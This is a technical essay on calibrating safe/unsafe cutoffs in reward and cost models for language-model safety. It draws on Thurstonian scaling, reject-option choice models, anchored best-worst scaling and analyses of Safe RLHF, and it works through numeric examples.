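Raters should share many different responses rather than rate the same one many times. Torgerson points out that people recognise complex items and may remember their earlier judgements, so repeated judgements are not independent. Two raters can be linked through a third. If the nurse shares responses with the pharmacist and the pharmacist shares others with a doctor, adding the two differences gives the difference between the nurse and the doctor, though the errors add up too. Comparisons could also link raters. If they show how far apart in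 harm two responses to one prompt are, the nurse can rate one and the pharmacist the other, provided that people perceive harm the same way when comparing and rating.

This assumes that the raters perceive the shared responses the same way. A nurse who sees every response as worse by 1 gives the same ratings as a nurse with a threshold lower by 1. The distinction hardly matters for predicting the nurse's labels, unless the difference in perception is limited to one topic. If the nurse saw only drug-related responses as worse, and the shared responses were all about weapons, the two raters would appear to have equal thresholds. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the nurse's drug-related batches were more harmful than the pharmacist's.

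Ignoring personal cutpoints can distort the scale. In *Ordered choices and heterogeneity in attribute processing*, Greene and Hensher warn that holding thresholds fixed can lead to incorrect estimates. Suppose half the raters have a threshold of 1 and half a threshold of 3, each with a spread of 0.5, and three responses lie at 2, 3 and 4. Together, the raters call these responses unsafe 50, 75 and 99 percent of the time. A model with a single threshold turns these percentages into positions of 0, 0.67 and 2.28, so two equal steps in harm come out as 0.67 and about 1.6. Nearly every rater is sure about the response at 2 and the two groups disagree, but the pooled 50 percent makes it look as if everybody is unsure.

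If the thresholds instead follow a normal distribution, Torgerson's law still fits the pooled data, but the spread it yields combines perceptual noise with disagreement about thresholds. A hierarchical model, which estimates each rater's cutpoints along with their distribution, can separate the two if the raters share enough responses.

### Two yes/no labels identify a mean and a spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train a network that outputs both a mean and a spread for each response, so that it can represent disagreement among raters. Comparisons alone leave the origin and the unit of such a model open. Their remedy is to add two yes/no labels for each response. In terms of harm, the labels record whether perceived harm reaches a lower threshold t1 and whether it reaches a higher threshold t2. (The paper calls these thresholds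 anchors, but they are not anchor items, the fixed examples that every rater judges.)

If q1 and q2 are the probabilities of a "yes" to each question, then

q1 = Φ( (s − t1) / w )  and  q2 = Φ( (s − t2) / w )

Let z1 and z2 be the z-scores of q1 and q2. Then s − t1 = w·z1 and s − t2 = w·z2. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes s and leaves

w = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2)  and  s = t1 + w·z1

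With thresholds of −1 and 1 and probabilities of 0.933 and 0.5, the z-scores are 1.5 and 0, so the spread is 2/1.5 = 1.33 and the mean is −1 + 1.33 × 1.5 = 1. A single label would not determine both the mean and the spread, because a probability of 0.933 at the threshold of −1 fits a mean of 0.5 with a spread of 1 and a mean of 2 with a spread of 2 equally well.

This is the law of categorical judgement with two fixed cutpoints. Fang and colleagues set the scale's origin and unit by assigning numbers to both thresholds, and other numbers would work equally well. With thresholds of 0 and 1, the same probabilities give a spread of 0.67 and a mean of 1, so the response still lies at the upper threshold.

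The thresholds must not be too close together or too extreme. If they are close, the two labels nearly always agree, so the second adds little information. With thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1 for the same response, the true probabilities are 0.795 and 0.750. Errors of 1.5 percentage points, giving 0.780 and 0.765, would raise the estimated spread from 1.33 to 4.0 and the mean from 1 to 3. With thresholds at −1 and 1, errors of the same size raise the spread only to 1.48 and the mean to 1.06. Extreme thresholds fail because almost every response gets the same label.

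In practice each response has only one pair of labels, so the network has to learn the label probabilities from similar responses. Fang and colleagues train it on the comparisons and the labels together, giving the labels a weight of 0.1. They also prove a bound on the error in the estimated means and spreads. The part of the bound due to sampling depends on the size of the smaller dataset, which suggests that a developer with a million comparisons and few labels should collect more labels.

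The first test of the method used simulated data with known means and spreads. The two labels allowed the network to recover both the means and the spreads. Even with 40 percent of the labels randomly changed, the network did better than a version without labels.

They then trained networks on four real preference datasets. The table gives some of the networks' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two responses. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

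| Training data, size | Bradley-Terry | Mean and spread, no labels | Labels from Skywork | Labels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
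| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

The labels helped most on MultiPref and made little difference to the 8B network on HelpSteer2. Identification may not explain all of the gain. The labels came from the scores of Skywork, an existing preference model, or of DeepSeek language models acting as judges, not from humans. Skywork alone reaches 93.1 percent on RewardBench, so the smaller networks also learn from its labels which responses are good. But they do more than copy, since three of the networks in the table that learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels scored higher than the 81.7 percent it reaches alone.

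With an estimate of the spread, a filter can act on a pessimistic estimate of harm, such as the level that only 10 percent of perceptions exceed. For a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.33, that level is 2.7. Fang and colleagues tested pessimistic estimates of quality in best-of-N sampling on 500 prompts, and more pessimistic estimates led to better choices, as scored by a separate preference model.

It is unclear what the fitted spread measures in the real experiments. The theory assumes that the labels come from the same noisy perceptions as the human choices, but here a machine gave each response a fixed score, and the researchers made the labels by cutting the scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The labels therefore contain no human disagreement, and the spread may partly reflect how hard it is to predict the machine's score.

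The thresholds also don't separate safe responses from unsafe ones, because they are percentiles and a quarter of the responses always fall beyond each one. If a dataset contained only laundry advice, a quarter of the answers would still land in the worst group. Likewise, a quarter of the answers in a dataset of poisoning instructions would land in the best group.

The scores also did not mainly measure harm. The DeepSeek judges rated six qualities from 1 to 10, and safety counted for 10 percent of the total. An answer that names a sedative and a dose would total 9.1 if a judge gave it 1 for safety and 10 for everything else. A polite refusal would total 5.95 if it got 1 for following instructions, 1 for completeness and 10 for the other four qualities. The method fixes a scale, but these experiments don't show that any point on it separates safe responses from unsafe ones. Fang and colleagues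 note that human annotators could score the responses instead. To set a safety cutoff, raters could say whether a response raises any concern and whether a system should block it. Both thresholds would then have a meaning, though they would still reflect those particular raters' judgements.

### Learning from satisfied and dissatisfied users

Ordinal regression can also use reactions that people give without being asked to rate anything. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model read each user's next message and inferred how satisfied the user was with the previous response. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, about 82 percent expressed no clear opinion, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. After filtering and some relabelling, the researchers had 186,000 responses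 in four ordered categories, numbered here from least to most dissatisfied: explicit satisfaction (1), positive engagement (2), error correction (3) and explicit rejection (4).

The network estimates three probabilities for each response: that dissatisfaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Training makes the observed categories as probable as possible, and the score is

score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

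The score is the expected category. A response with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 of crossing the three boundaries scores 2.6, but so does one with probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. The second response is more likely to draw some complaint, and the first is more likely to be rejected outright. A developer who cares about one boundary should therefore put the cutoff on the probability of crossing it rather than on the score, which treats the steps between categories as equal.

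Training on categories should make scores comparable between prompts, and Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 held-out responses that users had liked or disliked. They measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen disliked response as worse than a randomly chosen liked one, even when the two answer different prompts. WildReward did significantly better than models trained on comparisons, though it had some advantage because the test labels came from much the same procedure as its training data. The test also measures only ranking, so it does not check any particular cutoff. The paper reports a low calibration error as well, 2.76 percent against 8.81 percent for an older preference model, but this measures error in predicting which of two responses is better.

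Personal cutpoints are a particular problem with such data because each user reacts to answers to their own prompts, and two users seldom react to the same response. A prompt that easily annoyed users tend to write therefore looks the same as a prompt that tends to get bad answers. Training on many users may average out some of these differences, and Peng and colleagues found that the same amount of data produced a better model when it came from more users. But averaging cannot remove differences that vary with the topic, such as the annoyance of people whose dangerous requests the chatbot has refused.

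That last problem appeared in the experiments. Users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, so the researchers had a language model find and correct these labels. It changed only 572, about 0.3 percent of the dataset. Training the smaller of their two models without these corrections lowered its accuracy at preferring refusals of sensitive requests from 90.4 to 28.5 percent. A cutoff on that model's score would have blocked many of the refusals and let the dangerous answers through.

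## Comparisons that include an option to reject

Ordered ratings can locate a rater's threshold, but comparisons probably order responses somewhat more consistently. A developer can keep the comparisons and change the question so that the answers also depend on where the rater's threshold lies.

### Comparing two items with one

Thurstone described an experiment of this kind in 1952 in *The Measurement of Value*. Several hundred people chose between birthday presents. Some questions offered a choice between two single presents, and others between a pair of presents and a third present alone. Thurstone and the psychologist Lyle Jones published the method in 1957 in *The Rational Origin for Measuring Subjective Values*.

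For harm, raters would say whether responses A and B together are more harmful than C alone. If harms add up, then

P(A and B together judged more harmful than C) = σ( s(A) + s(B) − s(C) )

Now add the same number c to the score of every response:

(s(A) + c) + (s(B) + c) − (s(C) + c) = s(A) + s(B) − s(C) + c

The constant c counts twice in the bundle and once in the single response, so the raters' answers depend on it. Suppose ordinary comparisons put A at 1, B at 2 and C at 4, with an arbitrary origin, and raters split evenly between C and a bundle of A and B. The harms of A and B must then add up to the harm of C, so c must be 1 and the harms are 2, 3 and 5.

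Zero on this scale means no harm, since adding a response at zero makes a bundle neither worse nor better. A developer can therefore say that one response is twice as harmful as another, which would be meaningless if the zero point were arbitrary. But raters may tolerate some harm, so the threshold between safe and unsafe could lie anywhere above zero.

The method worked well for gifts. Thurstone reported that the experiment had located a zero point and shown that the values were additive. Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960), in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, obtained the same zero and unit for four of the same gifts by asking people to choose between lotteries and measuring each gift against receiving nothing. The additive rule had less support for food. Gulliksen (1955), in *Measurement of Subjective Values*, tested four rules for predicting the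 value of a combination from its parts, and a rule of diminishing returns fitted best, though not by much.

Stressful life events are closer to harm. Wainer, Fairbank and Hough (1978), in *Predicting the Impact of Simple and Compound Life Change Events*, asked 33 White-American and 41 Mexican-American students which events would have the greater impact, including combinations such as starting a business and having an unfaithful spouse. The summed impacts of the single events correlated at 0.95 and 0.93 with the measured impacts of the combinations. These correlations do not test the location of zero, because moving it changes every prediction by the same amount. On a common scale of impact, zero, meaning an event that changed nothing, was at −1.1 for the White-American students and −0.5 for the Mexican-American students. Leaving a club, at −1.25, therefore had less impact than no change for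 both groups. With samples this small, some of the discrepancy may be due to chance.

The harm of a bundle often differs from the sum of its items' harms. Two copies of a poison recipe are hardly worse than one, whereas an answer naming a drug and another giving the dose may be far worse together than their separate harms suggest. Any such difference shifts the estimated zero point. Suppose A and B have true harms of 2 and 3 but overlap so much that raters place the bundle at 4. The method then puts zero one unit too high and estimates the harms as 1 and 2. If raters judge a bundle only by its worst item, the milder item always comes out at zero, however harmful it is. A developer could detect this problem by using several bundles, because they would give different estimates of zero.

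Bundles are only one way of extending the task. Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, presents three methods that may recover the missing origin, all of which need information that ordinary comparisons lack. The paper evaluates them by comparing nested models, in which one model is a restricted version of another. Böckenholt (2006), in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses*, adds that without an origin, researchers cannot compare how much two people value the same item.

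### A preference model with a reject option

A simpler change to the question is to let raters reject every response shown. Rho and Lee built a preference model around this *reject option*, adapting the economist Daniel McFadden's model of how people choose among alternatives. Their scores measure quality, so the signs below are reversed to make higher scores mean more harm.

Let h(A) be the harm of response A minus the level of harm at which raters reject answers to that prompt. The rater picks the most acceptable response or rejects them all, with probabilities

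P(choose A) = exp(−h(A)) / (1 + Σ exp(−h(j)))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−h(j)))

The sum Σ runs over all the responses on the screen. The 1 stands for rejection, which has a score of zero by definition, and exp(0) is 1. This is the *multinomial logit* formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

h(A) = log( P(reject all) / P(choose A) )

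The score is thus the log-odds of rejecting every response rather than choosing A. A is acceptable if its score is negative and unacceptable if it is positive. If A is the only response, a score of zero means that half the raters would reject it, just as half the raters would label a response at the threshold "unsafe" in an ordered-response model.

In the top row of the table, two responses have quality scores of 1 and −1, so their harm scores are −1 and 1. The three terms are exp(1) = 2.718, exp(−1) = 0.368 and 1 for rejection, and they add up to 4.086. Each share is its term divided by this total. In the bottom row, both harm scores are 2 higher.

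| Harm scores | Milder response chosen | Worse response chosen | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.705 |

In both rows, raters who choose a response prefer the milder one by about 7.4 to 1. Ordinary comparisons would therefore give the same result in both cases, but the rejection rates differ.

Rejections also remove the prompt offsets. In the earlier example, one possible set of scores put the three wine-stain answers between −5 and −3 and the three sedative answers between 5 and 7. Raters would then reject all the stain answers 0.4 percent of the time and all the sedative answers 99 percent of the time. If both trios instead scored 0, 1 and 2, raters would reject each trio 40 percent of the time.

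The sedative prompt also shows a drawback of the reject option. When raters reject everything 99 percent of the time, they provide almost no evidence about which answer is worst. Market researchers avoid this problem with a *dual-response* design, in which people first choose between the options and then say whether they would accept any of them. A safety interface could do the same by asking which answer is less harmful and then whether that answer is acceptable.

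### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested their method by having a small language model continue the openings of film reviews. An answer counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier scored it as more positive than negative. A program simulated all the raters. For each choice, it added random noise to the classifier's scores for two answers and to a score of 0 for rejection, then picked the option with the highest result. The researchers trained the preference model on 10,000 such choices.

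They then used the model for best-of-N sampling. *False acceptances*, unacceptable answers that the model scored as acceptable, rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, which is the doubling mentioned earlier. Picking the answer with the highest estimated score favours answers that the model overrates. When nearly every candidate is bad, extra candidates mostly add chances for this mistake.

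The remedy was to make the cutoff stricter when there are more candidates. Rho and Lee collected the scores of answers to prompts for which the language model rarely produces anything acceptable. Suppose 90 percent of these individual answers score as unacceptable. With 16 candidates, the cutoff is set so that all 16 fail 90 percent of the time. Each one must then fail with probability 0.9^(1/16), or 99.3 percent, so the cutoff has to be much stricter. In the experiment, the harm cutoff moved from 0 to −0.60 for 16 candidates and to −0.75 for 32. The system generated 16 answers, stopped if the best one passed, and otherwise generated 16 more.

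This guardrail reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63 (70 percent). It also withheld 548 acceptable answers, compared with 74 before, so the share of acceptable answers that passed fell from 95.4 to 65.7 percent. A version that generated the same two batches but kept the cutoff at 0 made 225 false acceptances, so the improvement came from the stricter cutoff, not from splitting the candidates into batches. With the cutoff at 0, more than half of the unacceptable winners passed, so even a correctly defined zero can be a poor cutoff for answers that a system has selected for their good scores.

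The experiment is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, because the program generated choices with exactly the noise that the formula assumes and used the same rejection standard for every prompt. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because sentiment is usually visible throughout a review, whereas a dangerous answer may differ from a harmless one by a single number. People also disagree about harm and may reject responses for being useless or badly written. To test whether the zero point marks a safety threshold, researchers would need human rejections of harmful responses and separate safe/unsafe labels to check them against.

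### When rejections put zero in the wrong place

The formula assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the odds of choosing A over rejecting everything do not depend on which other responses raters see. Suppose a response has a harm score of 0, so that raters reject it half the time when they see it alone. If they see it with a near-identical copy, the formula predicts that they will reject both only a third of the time. But most people who reject an answer would also reject its copy, so the rejection rate should stay near 50 percent, with each copy getting 25 percent of the choices. Fitting the formula to those shares gives a harm score of log(0.50/0.25), or 0.69, so adding the copy moves the response from borderline to unacceptable.

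Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation for responses to a single prompt, but say that tasks with correlated alternatives need a richer model of the noise. Labelling safety data may well be such a task, since one language model often gives several similar answers to the same prompt.

The rejection standard may also vary between prompts. Rho and Lee expect people to demand more from an answer to a factual question than from a piece of creative writing. They do not estimate the standard separately, so each score measures only a response's distance from the standard for its own prompt. If raters tolerate more detail about poisons in a crime story than in a direct answer, a story and an answer with equal scores may contain different amounts of dangerous detail. This is a problem for a developer whose policy applies one standard to all prompts, though not for one who wants to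 follow the raters' sense of context.

The proportion of rejections in the training data matters too. Machine-learning engineers often rebalance data when one answer is rare, for example by repeating the rare cases. Here that shifts the origin. Let Q be the true share of an answer and H its share after rebalancing. In Rho and Lee's quality units, every score changes by

log( H(response) / Q(response) ) − log( H(reject) / Q(reject) )

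Suppose raters see two responses at a time, reject both in 20 percent of cases and choose each response in 40 percent. If an engineer raises the share of rejections to 40 percent, each response's share falls to 30 percent. The log of the ratio between each response's share and the rejection share then changes by log(0.30/0.40) − log(0.40/0.20), or −0.98. Every harm score therefore rises by 0.98, so a response at −0.5 moves to 0.48 and becomes unacceptable.

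An engineer who knows both sets of shares can subtract the shift afterwards. Collecting more data on dangerous prompts is also safe in principle, because the bias comes from selecting cases by the raters' answers, not prompts by topic. It may be necessary, because with only 10 rejections in 1,000 judgements of a single response, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.32.

The layout of the question can also shift the zero point. *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling* (Beisecker, Schlereth and Eggers, 2021) cites studies in which people rejected all the options twice as often in a dual-response design as when rejection was one of the choices. A layout change that raised rejections from 20 to 40 percent would shift the average score about as far as the rebalancing did, and there would be no known true share to correct it with. The paper also cites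 evidence that a reject option makes people less drawn to the middle option and more drawn to an option that looks good beside a clearly inferior one.

### Fixed items as anchors

A developer can avoid rejections altogether by having raters compare every response with the same borderline item. If the borderline item has a score of zero and a share p of raters judge response A to be more harmful, Bradley-Terry gives

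s(A) = log( p / (1 − p) )

If 88 percent of raters judge A to be more harmful than the harm threshold, A scores 2 above the threshold in log-odds. The estimate is most precise near the threshold. Far above it, almost all raters agree, and a change from 99 to 99.5 percent, which is hard to measure, raises the score from 4.6 to 5.3. Safe RLHF represents the threshold with a virtual borderline response, which has a score but no text.

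When a real borderline item marks the line, raters only make comparisons and don't need to know which item it is. Whoever chooses the item still has to make the absolute judgement. The pharmacy in the earlier example could use an answer that its guideline only just permits, which would place zero at the policy line. This works only if raters see the item the way the guideline's author does. Using several borderline items would show whether one of them is misleading, because the distances between them should match the raters' comparisons.

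Health economists have a similar problem when they value health states, and can anchor the scale by fixing two of them. According to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, Fanshel and Bush first proposed using Thurstone's model to value health. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Modeling Subjective Health Outcomes*, describe how researchers can fix "death" at 0 and "perfect health" at 1. If comparisons put death at −2, perfect health at 3 and a chronic illness at 0.5, the illness has a value of (0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.5, on the new scale. States that people consider worse than death get negative values.

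Harm has no equally obvious pair of anchors. A refusal is not a reliable zero, because refusing to tell someone how to treat an overdose, for example, can be harmful. With two well-chosen anchors, such as a harmless answer at 0 and a usable poison recipe at 1, a developer would still have to decide where to set the cutoff between them.

### Adding a threshold question to best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, raters pick the two extremes from a small set, which again gives only relative scores. *Anchored* best-worst scaling adds a question about acceptability. Beisecker and colleagues compared four such questions in a study of 496 people choosing charities and other organisations to donate to. Each person saw nine organisations in 12 sets of three and picked the ones they were most and least likely to support. In three versions, people also said after each set whether all, some or none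 of the organisations were acceptable, how many were, or whether the one they had not picked was. In the fourth, they judged each organisation separately at the end. A study of 306 people choosing environmental actions repeated the three versions that asked about each set.

| Threshold question | Consistent classifications, donations | Consistent classifications, environment |
|---|---|---|
| All, some or none | 89% | 85% |
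| How many | 82% | 74% |
| Is the middle one acceptable? | 92% | 89% |

A classification was consistent if a person never called the same item acceptable in one set and unacceptable in another. In simulations, asking how many items were acceptable recovered the threshold most accurately because the answer provides the most information. Real people were least consistent with that question, perhaps partly because asking about only the middle item gives them fewer chances to contradict themselves. All four versions of the question gave the same two organisations as those the average person would support, which suggests that the threshold did not depend much on the wording.

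For harm, a rater could pick the most and least harmful of three responses and then say whether the middle one is safe. A "yes" implies that the least harmful response is also safe, and a "no" implies that the most harmful one is also unsafe. Raters could instead be asked whether all, some or none of the items in a set are acceptable. For this question, Orme, who works for the survey-software company Sawtooth, prefers sets of four to larger ones because people answer "some" more often as the sets grow, and that answer gives the least information about where the threshold lies.

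### Discarded rejections

Some developers already collect rejections but discard them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators which of two responses was better and by how much, with six possible answers plus "Neither response is valid". It excluded the "neither" votes from the training data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offered the same option for a larger dataset and removed every sample for which any of its three to five annotators chose it.

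Discarding rejections makes sense for a model that only has to rank responses, but it is the extreme case of rebalancing. As the share of rejections falls to zero, the shift in the scores grows without limit. A reject-option model trained on data without rejections would predict that raters always accept at least one response, whatever the responses contain.

Keeping the votes might not produce a safety threshold either. The HelpSteer2 instructions reserve "neither" for responses so bad that picking a winner is pointless, so an annotator who sees two dangerous answers, one clearly worse than the other, should pick the milder one. HelpSteer3 also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotation, so most of its rejections probably concern usefulness or correctness.

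People also disagree about when to reject everything. *PairPref* (2026) tests when chatbots should use what they remember about a user's preferences. Two annotators each marked all the acceptable replies in 395 situations with four replies each. At least one annotator found no acceptable reply in 46 situations, but both did so in only 20. A rule that drops a situation when either annotator rejects all four replies would remove all 46, including 26 in which the other annotator accepted at least one. Those 26 are evidence about where the two annotators' thresholds differ.

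## Cost models trained on comparisons and safe/unsafe labels

A reject option adds one absolute judgement to each comparison. Raters can instead label every response as safe or unsafe and then compare the responses, and one model can learn from both the labels and the comparisons. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this design to train chatbots under a limit on harm. Its *cost model* is a preference model whose score, the *cost*, represents harm, with zero intended to mark the line between safe and unsafe.

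### A borderline response with a cost of zero

Raters first checked each response, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the responses to each prompt, usually three to six, by harmlessness and separately by helpfulness.

Write C(A) for the cost of response A. Suppose raters label A unsafe and B safe, and judge A more harmful than B. Training minimises the *loss*, a measure of how badly the costs fit these answers:

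loss = −log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(C(A)) − log σ(−C(B))

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry term for the comparison. The other two come from the labels, and they are small when A's cost is well above zero and B's is well below it.

The label terms are also comparisons. Imagine a borderline response Z with a cost of zero. Bradley-Terry gives

P(A judged more harmful than Z) = σ(C(A) − C(Z)) = σ(C(A))

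An "unsafe" label therefore counts as a judgement that A is worse than Z, and a "safe" label as a judgement that Z is worse. Z has no text and no rater sees it, but it sets the zero point of the cost scale. With costs of 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, the loss terms are 0.13 for the comparison, 0.20 for A's label and 0.47 for B's label. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.13 but raises the term for B's label to 2.58.

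From the second round of training, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on the square of every cost. Such a penalty would fix the zero point of the cost scale even without labels, but only by convention.

### Which results test the cutoff

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and ran three rounds of collecting judgements, fitting a cost model and retraining the chatbot. They tested each cost model on judgements that were not in its training data, and also tested another model trained on data from all three rounds.

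| Cost model | Pairs in the right order | Responses on the right side of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| All rounds | 70.44% | 85.83% |

Only the last column tests the cutoff, and it does not separate safe responses scored as unsafe from unsafe responses scored as safe. The drop after the first round may come from harder cases. Researchers had begun writing prompts to defeat the chatbot, and some of its failures combined a refusal with harmful content. For example, when asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first retrained chatbot declined to answer but also suggested a small, concealed knife.

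Dai and colleagues report that raters agreed 66.53 percent of the time on "safety". This figure probably describes the harmlessness comparisons, since they contrast it with 61.65 percent for a single overall preference. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report 81.68 percent agreement on safety labels and 60.91 percent on harmlessness comparisons for a related dataset. The figure for labels is the relevant one for the cutoff. If all raters depart from the consensus independently and equally often, 81.68 percent agreement implies that each does so about 10 percent of the time. A model that predicted the consensus perfectly would match only 90 percent of individual labels, so an accuracy of 85 percent is fairly close to the ceiling. The first round's 95.62 percent is above that ceiling, so those labels were probably more consistent.

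The comparisons also depend on the labels. In *BeaverTails*, raters saw the safety labels while ranking and had to rank every unsafe response as more harmful than every safe one. A comparison between a safe and an unsafe response therefore mostly repeats their labels. This may help explain why the costs form two separate clusters, because raters had to order two responses just either side of the safe/unsafe boundary the same way as two that were far apart.

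Ji and colleagues also tried replacing the cost model with 14 safety classifiers, and the resulting chatbot did worse. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the cost-model chatbot to the original Alpaca-7B on harmlessness 82.57 percent of the time. The figure was 64.50 percent when training used the highest of the classifiers' probabilities and 59.07 percent when it used their average. Comparisons may help because they still distinguish bad answers from worse ones when a classifier's probability is already close to 1. These two results bear on how useful the cost model's ordering of answers is, but they provide little evidence about the position of its zero cutoff.

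Dai and colleagues also reduced the share of harmful responses from 53.08 to 2.45 percent over the three rounds. But they set the limit on the average cost at zero only in the first round, then lowered it to −3, at which the model predicts a 5 percent chance of an "unsafe" label. A limit on the average can also allow individual failures, since nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average −3.

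Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested the cutoff more directly in a later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They asked people to grade the safety of responses, counted grades of 3 or lower as unsafe, and compared the grades with the costs. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, as it should. This supports the cutoff on average, but the costs varied around each grade, so individual responses could still be misclassified.

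### One zero for every prompt and every rater

The loss gives the borderline response a cost of zero for every prompt. As with the reject option, this zero marks the standard raters apply to each prompt, and the amount of harm at that standard may differ between prompts.

The *BeaverTails* guidelines set different standards for different topics. An invented account of an election in Ukraine counts as safe, because the error does not concern safety, law or morality. Wrongly reassuring someone about eating 4,000 milligrams of salt counts as unsafe, and so does sneering at a politician's supporters. A filter that enforces these guidelines can use zero as the cost threshold for every topic. Averaging costs across topics, as the training limit does, is harder to justify, because a political insult and a poison recipe with equal costs may not be equally harmful.

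The loss also has no term for individual raters. Dai and colleagues tried to make raters consistent by screening them and checking their labels. Only 70 of about 200 candidates passed a test requiring 90 percent agreement with the researchers' answers, and the researchers accepted a batch of labels only if a sample reached the same level. The resulting zero is probably closer to where the researchers thought the policy drew the line than to the average of the raters' own thresholds. A developer enforcing a policy may prefer that, but agreement among people trained on one guideline is poor evidence that others would draw the line in the same place.

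### When labels and comparisons are not equally noisy

Comparisons fix the unit of the cost scale, but the labels may follow a steeper or flatter curve. A model that allows for this keeps the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons and gives the labels a slope of their own:

P(A labelled unsafe) = σ(β·(s(A) − t))

Here t is the threshold and β is the slope of the label curve. Safe RLHF sets t to 0 and β to 1. Setting t to 0 only chooses an origin, but setting β to 1 makes an assumption about raters that could be false. A clear checklist of harms could raise β above 1 by making labels more consistent than comparisons. Differences between raters' thresholds could push β below 1 because they add noise to the pooled labels but not to the comparisons.

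Suppose the true value of β is 3, and a prompt has four responses. One lies 0.3 above the threshold, and the other three lie 1.5 below it. Then 71 percent of raters call the first response unsafe, and only 1 percent call any given milder one unsafe. In comparisons, 86 percent judge the first response worse than any given milder one. The table shows the result when a model must fit these answers with a slope of 1.

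| Model | Cost of first response | Cost of each milder response | Predicted share judging the first worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct slope of 3 | 0.30 | −1.50 | 86% |
| Slope of 1, two label terms per comparison | 0.41 | −3.0 | 97% |
| Slope of 1, far more comparisons than labels | −0.32 | −2.1 | 86% |

The middle row uses the balance in Safe RLHF's loss. The labels are so one-sided that, with a slope of 1, the model can reproduce them only by moving the responses further apart. Every response stays on the correct side of zero, but the gap nearly doubles, from 1.8 to 3.4.

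In the bottom row, the comparisons fix the gap at 1.8, so the labels can affect only the constant that the model adds to all four costs. The best constant makes the predicted number of "unsafe" labels equal the observed number, which averages 0.74 when each of the four responses gets one label. At a cost of −1.5, a model with a slope of 1 predicts that 18 percent of the labels on each milder response will be "unsafe", but the actual share is 1 percent. Matching the observed number therefore lowers all four costs by 0.62, and the first response then counts as safe even though 71 percent of raters call it unsafe.

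The error can also go the other way. If the true slope is 0.5, a response 0.3 below the threshold would get a cost of 0.28 alongside the same three milder ones. The filter would block it even though 54 percent of raters call it safe. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help, because the model would still have the wrong slope. Estimating β as well would fix this, but requires labels for responses at different distances from the threshold. Alternatively, a developer can set the cutoff after training, as Meta did for Llama 2.

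### Can comparisons push safe responses over the line?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons can overwhelm the safe/unsafe labels. If a prompt has k responses, raters supply k labels but can compare k(k−1)/2 pairs, so 10 responses give 10 labels and up to 45 comparisons. Raters must choose even when both responses are harmless, and each choice raises the cost the model assigns to the response they consider worse.

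Their example has two responses that raters label safe. The milder one has a fixed cost of −0.9. Raters compare the two N times and always judge the other one more harmful, and that response also has K "safe" labels. Its best-fitting cost, C, satisfies

N·(1 − σ(C + 0.9)) = K·σ(C)

The left side is the upward push from the comparisons, and the right side is the downward push from the labels. At a cost of zero, each comparison pushes up by 0.29 and each label pushes down by 0.5, so the response's cost rises above zero once there are more than 1.73 comparisons per label. If k responses give k(k−1)/2 comparisons and k labels, five responses are enough.

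The calculation is correct, but it does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Their loss includes both responses' labels with each pair, so the labels of five responses appear 20 times across ten pairs. In the example, each comparison would add one label term for the response in question, and that response's cost would settle at −0.45, halfway between the milder response and the line, however many comparisons there were.

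The same reasoning applies to any number of responses if the labels and comparisons are consistent. If the safe response with the highest cost had a cost above zero, then in each pair with another safe response, its label would push the cost down by more than 0.5 and the comparison would push it up by at most 0.5. Comparisons with unsafe responses would also push it down, so the cost could not stay above zero. This assumes the model can adjust each cost independently, which a real network cannot quite do because changing one response's cost also changes the costs of similar responses.

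Pandit and colleagues also calculate the loss for a correctly scored pair, with the safe response at −0.92 and the unsafe one at 2.61. They get a large penalty because they enter the safe response as the more harmful of the two. With the roles corrected, the comparison term is only 0.03.

Their measurements are more troubling. They trained their own cost model, a safety classifier, on Safe RLHF's training data and compared it with Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 of Safe RLHF's test examples.

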